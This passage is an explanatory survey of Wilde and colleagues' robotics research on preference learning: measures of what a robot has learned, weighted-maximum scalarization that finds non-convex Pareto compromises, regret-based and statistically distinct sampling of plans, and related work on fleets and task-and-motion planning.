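Wilde's 2020 simulations left open how to measure what a robot has learned. Path error in one situation predicted path error in others well in Driver but not in Mobile. At Delft, Wilde and Alonso-Mora studied this problem in *Do we use the Right Measure?* (2023), which they presented at a robot learning conference in 2022.

### How to tell what a robot has learned

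To evaluate a robot with simulated users, researchers usually either compare its learned weights with the true ones, often by cosine similarity, or calculate what share of the best possible reward its path earns. They can also test how well the robot predicts the user's choices. This test works with real people too, but the result depends on which choices the researchers include.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora showed how comparing weights or comparing paths can mislead, using a car-like robot and a user who cares equally about short and smooth paths, with weights of (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights, so comparing weights cannot separate them. On one trip, the first estimate earns 98% of the best reward and the second earns 92%. On a trip to a different goal, the first earns 95% and the second finds the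 best path. The first estimate therefore looks better if paths are compared only on the first trip, even though it does worse on the second.

They also proved that unless the cosine is exactly 1, there is no limit on how much reward the robot might lose. The traffic rules from the factory study can illustrate this. Suppose the user's true penalty is 10 seconds per edge and the robot has learned 9.9. If a shortcut crosses n edges of the area and saves 9.95 seconds per edge, the robot takes it, although by the user's weights it is 0.05n seconds worse than going around. That loss grows without limit as the shortcut gets longer, but it stays below 1% of the path's combined travel time and penalty. A second theorem shows that a robot can earn nearly all the possible reward in training and almost none in new situations with the same estimate.

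To see how often such problems arise, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated the car-like robot, Driver, and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random sets of weights, picked some to represent users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates, without running any learning algorithm. Over 1,000 combinations of user and situation, the average correlation between the cosine and the share of reward was only 0.41 to 0.45, depending on the simulation. In individual combinations it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96.

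The share of reward in training also did not reliably predict the share in a test. The average correlation was 0.44 for the car-like robot, 0.48 for Driver and 0.80 for the arm. In Driver the rank correlation was 0.76, so the order of the estimates was more consistent between training and test than their exact scores. The 2020 study had found a much stronger correlation for path error in Driver, but it used weights the robot had learned, while random estimates include many that a robot would be unlikely to learn.

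Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend measuring reward in several test situations, and suggest looking for those where the learned weights do worst. They also suggest adjusting the weights after learning by choosing the set with the best worst-case result in other situations from among all those that do equally well in training. They tested neither suggestion and did not examine how many published results the problem affects.

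*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure for people who design reward functions for reinforcement learning. The measure compares a person's preferences between distributions of paths (the paths a robot might produce and how likely each is) with the preferences that the reward function implies. Like Wilde and Alonso-Mora's recommendation, it judges a reward function by behaviour instead of by its weights. But it starts from a person's stated preferences, so it does not need a simulated user with known weights. It is more like predicting choices, and a good score may likewise depend on which behaviours the person compared.

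### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot find

Four of Wilde's other papers from Delft are about which compromises between objectives are available to a user, not how to learn which one the user wants. This affects learning because a robot that learns weights for the objectives can offer only the compromises that some set of weights produces.

Suppose a hospital can run its delivery robots in four ways:

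| Plan | Average wait (minutes) | Distance driven (km) | Sum of the two | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Balanced | 32 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Economical | 50 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Poor | 40 | 45 | 85 | 45 |

Balanced is better than Poor on both waiting and distance, so nobody who cares only about those two objectives should choose Poor. The other three make up the Pareto front, because each can improve on one objective only by getting worse on the other.

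A planner that minimises a weighted sum of waiting time and distance will never choose Balanced, whatever the weights. Balanced adds 22 minutes of waiting and saves 18 km compared with Fast, so it scores better than Fast only if a minute counts for less than 0.82 km. It saves 18 minutes and adds 22 km compared with Economical, so it scores better than Economical only if a minute counts for more than 1.22 km. No weight meets both conditions. On a graph of waiting time against distance, Balanced lies above the straight line from Fast to Economical, in a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

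This also matters for preference learning. A manager can reasonably prefer Balanced to both Fast and Economical, but a robot that models preferences as a weighted sum would have to treat one of those two answers as a mistake.

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, studied an alternative that was already known in optimisation but that few roboticists used. The journal version appeared in 2024. The planner multiplies each objective by its weight, as before, but scores a path by the largest result instead of the total:

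cost = max(w₁f₁, w₂f₂, …) + ρ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the values of the objectives. The number ρ is very small and only breaks ties, which keeps the planner from picking a path that is needlessly bad on objectives other than the largest.

With equal weights, Balanced now scores 32 and wins easily. The same approach can reach any plan on the Pareto front if each weight is set to 1 divided by that plan's value for the objective, which for Balanced is 1/32 for both. The plan then scores 1, ignoring the tie-break. Another plan could score lower only by being better on every objective, and no such plan exists if the first is on the front.

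Wilde and colleagues compared the two formulas in simulations of single robots and cars, using 200 random sets of weights for each. On a map with 1,000 points, where the objectives were path length and total closeness to obstacles, the maximum produced 40 distinct compromises and the sum produced 11. The maximum also produced more in a simple problem with two obstacles (17 against 9) and in Driver (29 against 22). The largest gap between neighbouring compromises was smaller with the maximum in every problem. The difference was greatest in the problem with two obstacles, where the gap was 0.15 with the maximum and 0.49 with the sum, with each objective scaled from 0 to 1.

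The disadvantage of using a maximum is that planning takes more computing time. With a weighted sum, a planner needs to store only the best way to reach each point on the map. With a maximum, storing only the best way can discard the right path. Suppose one way to a junction adds 10 to the first objective and 30 to the second, and another adds 25 to both. With equal weights, the second way looks better at the junction because its maximum is 25 rather than 30. But if the rest of the trip adds 20 to the first objective, the first way is better, with a maximum of 30 rather than 45.

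The planner therefore has to keep every way of reaching a point unless another is at least as good on all objectives and better on one. Wilde and colleagues proved that finding the best path on a map is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as maps grow. Planners that adjust a path continuously, without a network of points, do not have this extra difficulty.

Their algorithm always finds the best path but can take exponential time. A faster version stores only a limited number of paths to each point. On maps with 2,000 points, a limit of 50 gave paths within 0.1% of the best. This took about 250 times as long as ordinary shortest-path planning, but less than three seconds. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut the average time to less than half a second, and with this estimate even a limit of five gave nearly optimal paths.

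The exact algorithm takes much longer on larger problems. Kalavadia and colleagues ran it on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with 7,500 points and three objectives, and it took an average of 1,048 seconds. Their own method took 2.7 seconds and found paths about 1% worse than the best. It repeatedly removes a stretch of the path and replans it using a weighted sum of the objectives with new weights. This often works because planning with a weighted sum may find each stretch of a path even when it cannot find the whole path.

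Wilde and colleagues suggested using the maximum to model users, since it can represent more preferences with the same number of weights. They did not test this with people, and the approach would still need a way to determine the weights.

### Choosing which compromises to offer

A user can't look through hundreds of plans, and computing each one may be slow. Using evenly spaced weights to pick a few plans works poorly, because many of the weights may lead to nearly the same plan while large parts of the Pareto front go unexplored. Botros, Sadeghi, Wilde, Alonso-Mora and Smith developed a method that chooses weights by regret, first in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) and then in a longer journal paper, *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems* (2024).

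The algorithm first finds the best plan for each objective alone. In the hospital, these are the Fast and Economical plans. If waiting and distance each have a weight of one half, both plans have a weighted sum of 30. An undiscovered plan might have a lower sum, but not one below 10, because every plan has a wait of at least 10 minutes and a distance of at least 10 km. The sum for either known plan is therefore at most 20 above that of the best plan.

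The algorithm calculates such a limit for each unexplored range of weights, then solves the planning problem at the weights where the limit is highest. Here it would find that 30 is the lowest cost at equal weights. This shows that Fast and Economical cover every possible weighted sum, so the algorithm can stop.

For any weights a user might have, the method guarantees that at least one of the plans it finds is within a known amount of the best. In simulations with different robots and numbers of objectives, it clearly outperformed evenly spaced weights. The 2024 paper extended it to planners that find only approximate solutions and to problems with random inputs. But the guarantee applies to weighted sums, so a set of plans with zero regret can still leave out part of the front, such as Balanced in the hospital example.

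Random demand can also make plans hard to tell apart. If two plans have average waits of 20 and 21 minutes, but each can vary by five minutes from day to day, an operator would hardly notice the difference. In *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) developed a method that offers only plans whose results are measurably different. In their simulations, two to eight robots served 100 to 200 delivery requests that arrived at random. The objectives were to deliver promptly, limit total distance, and keep robots out of places such as a busy lobby.

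The algorithm tests each plan on 20 random sequences of requests. It then finds two neighbouring sets of weights whose average results are far apart and tries the weights halfway between them. It adds the new plan only if its results differ enough from those of every plan already on the list. The test uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

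h = e^(−D)

Here h estimates the chance of mistaking one plan's results for the other's. Identical distributions give an h of 1, and the experiments required 0.1 or less. If trying a halfway point produces nothing new, the algorithm gives that gap a lower priority, because otherwise it could search there forever.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that, with the similarity test switched off, the algorithm needs only a finite number of tries to find every solution that a weighted sum can produce. The proof assumes that each solution is best over some range of weights, however small.

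In an example with two objectives and a budget of 10 tries, the method returned nine plans with an average h of 0.05. Evenly spaced weights gave an average of 0.28 and left larger gaps. In some tests with two objectives, evenly spaced weights left smaller gaps if they used the full budget, but many of the resulting plans were hard to tell apart. The new method's advantage was greater with three objectives. However, the method did not always meet its own standard on new requests, and in one difficult setting with eight robots the average h was 0.12.

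Finding ten plans took about 13 minutes with two objectives and 17 with three. For a city-wide ride-sharing service, simulating one sequence of requests can take up to a day. The method relies on weighted sums because existing fleet planners cannot minimise a weighted maximum.

No users took part in the study. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proposed that an operator could choose between pairs of plans, as in Wilde's earlier work, and that researchers should study how people choose when the results overlap.

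### Fleets, measurements and the latest papers

TU Delft's list of Wilde's papers includes other work on fleets. With Alonso-Mora, he studied how to assign tasks when robots can't tell whether a corridor is blocked until they reach it, and which types of robot to buy on a limited budget. Their method for choosing a fleet served every task on a much smaller budget than a simple method that makes the best immediate choice at each step. With Botros and others, he developed a way to prioritize requests that have waited a long time. At moderate demand, it reduced both the average wait and the wait that only 5% of requests exceed.

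Wilde's work with Dutta and Smith on where robots should take measurements includes planning whole routes of limited length. They continued this in *Informative Path Planning for Active Regression with Gaussian Processes via Sparse Optimization* (2025). A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can estimate values between measurements and how uncertain those estimates are. This research is not about user preferences.

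Wilde has continued to work with Delft since moving to Dalhousie. In *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Physically Grounded Task and Motion Plans*, Matoses Gimenez, Wilde and colleagues (2025) studied robots that must decide which actions to take and how to carry them out. A standard planner first produces a sequence of actions, such as driving to a table, grasping a block and placing it on another table. The robot then tries many versions of this sequence in a physics simulator, varying details such as where it stops or lets go. It keeps the best-scoring successful versions, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats.

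This lets the robot find solutions that nobody programmed explicitly. In one task, it let a block slide down a ramp-shaped obstacle to the table instead of carrying it around. In another, it pushed a stick so that a block fell into a box. The team demonstrated the method in simulation and on a real robot. The method optimises only one sequence of actions and assumes that the sequence is physically possible. The designer supplies the cost function, so the robot does not learn anyone's preferences. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues published the final version in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026.

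The publication index rankdblp also lists a 2026 preprint by Max Lodel, Wilde, Robert Babuska and Alonso-Mora, but doesn't give its title. It may be related to Lodel's Delft thesis, *Combining Learning and Planning for Autonomous Search in Unknown Environments* (2025). Wilde's listed co-authors for 2025 and 2026 are all colleagues from Delft or Waterloo, and the index does not yet include a paper with members of his Dalhousie lab.
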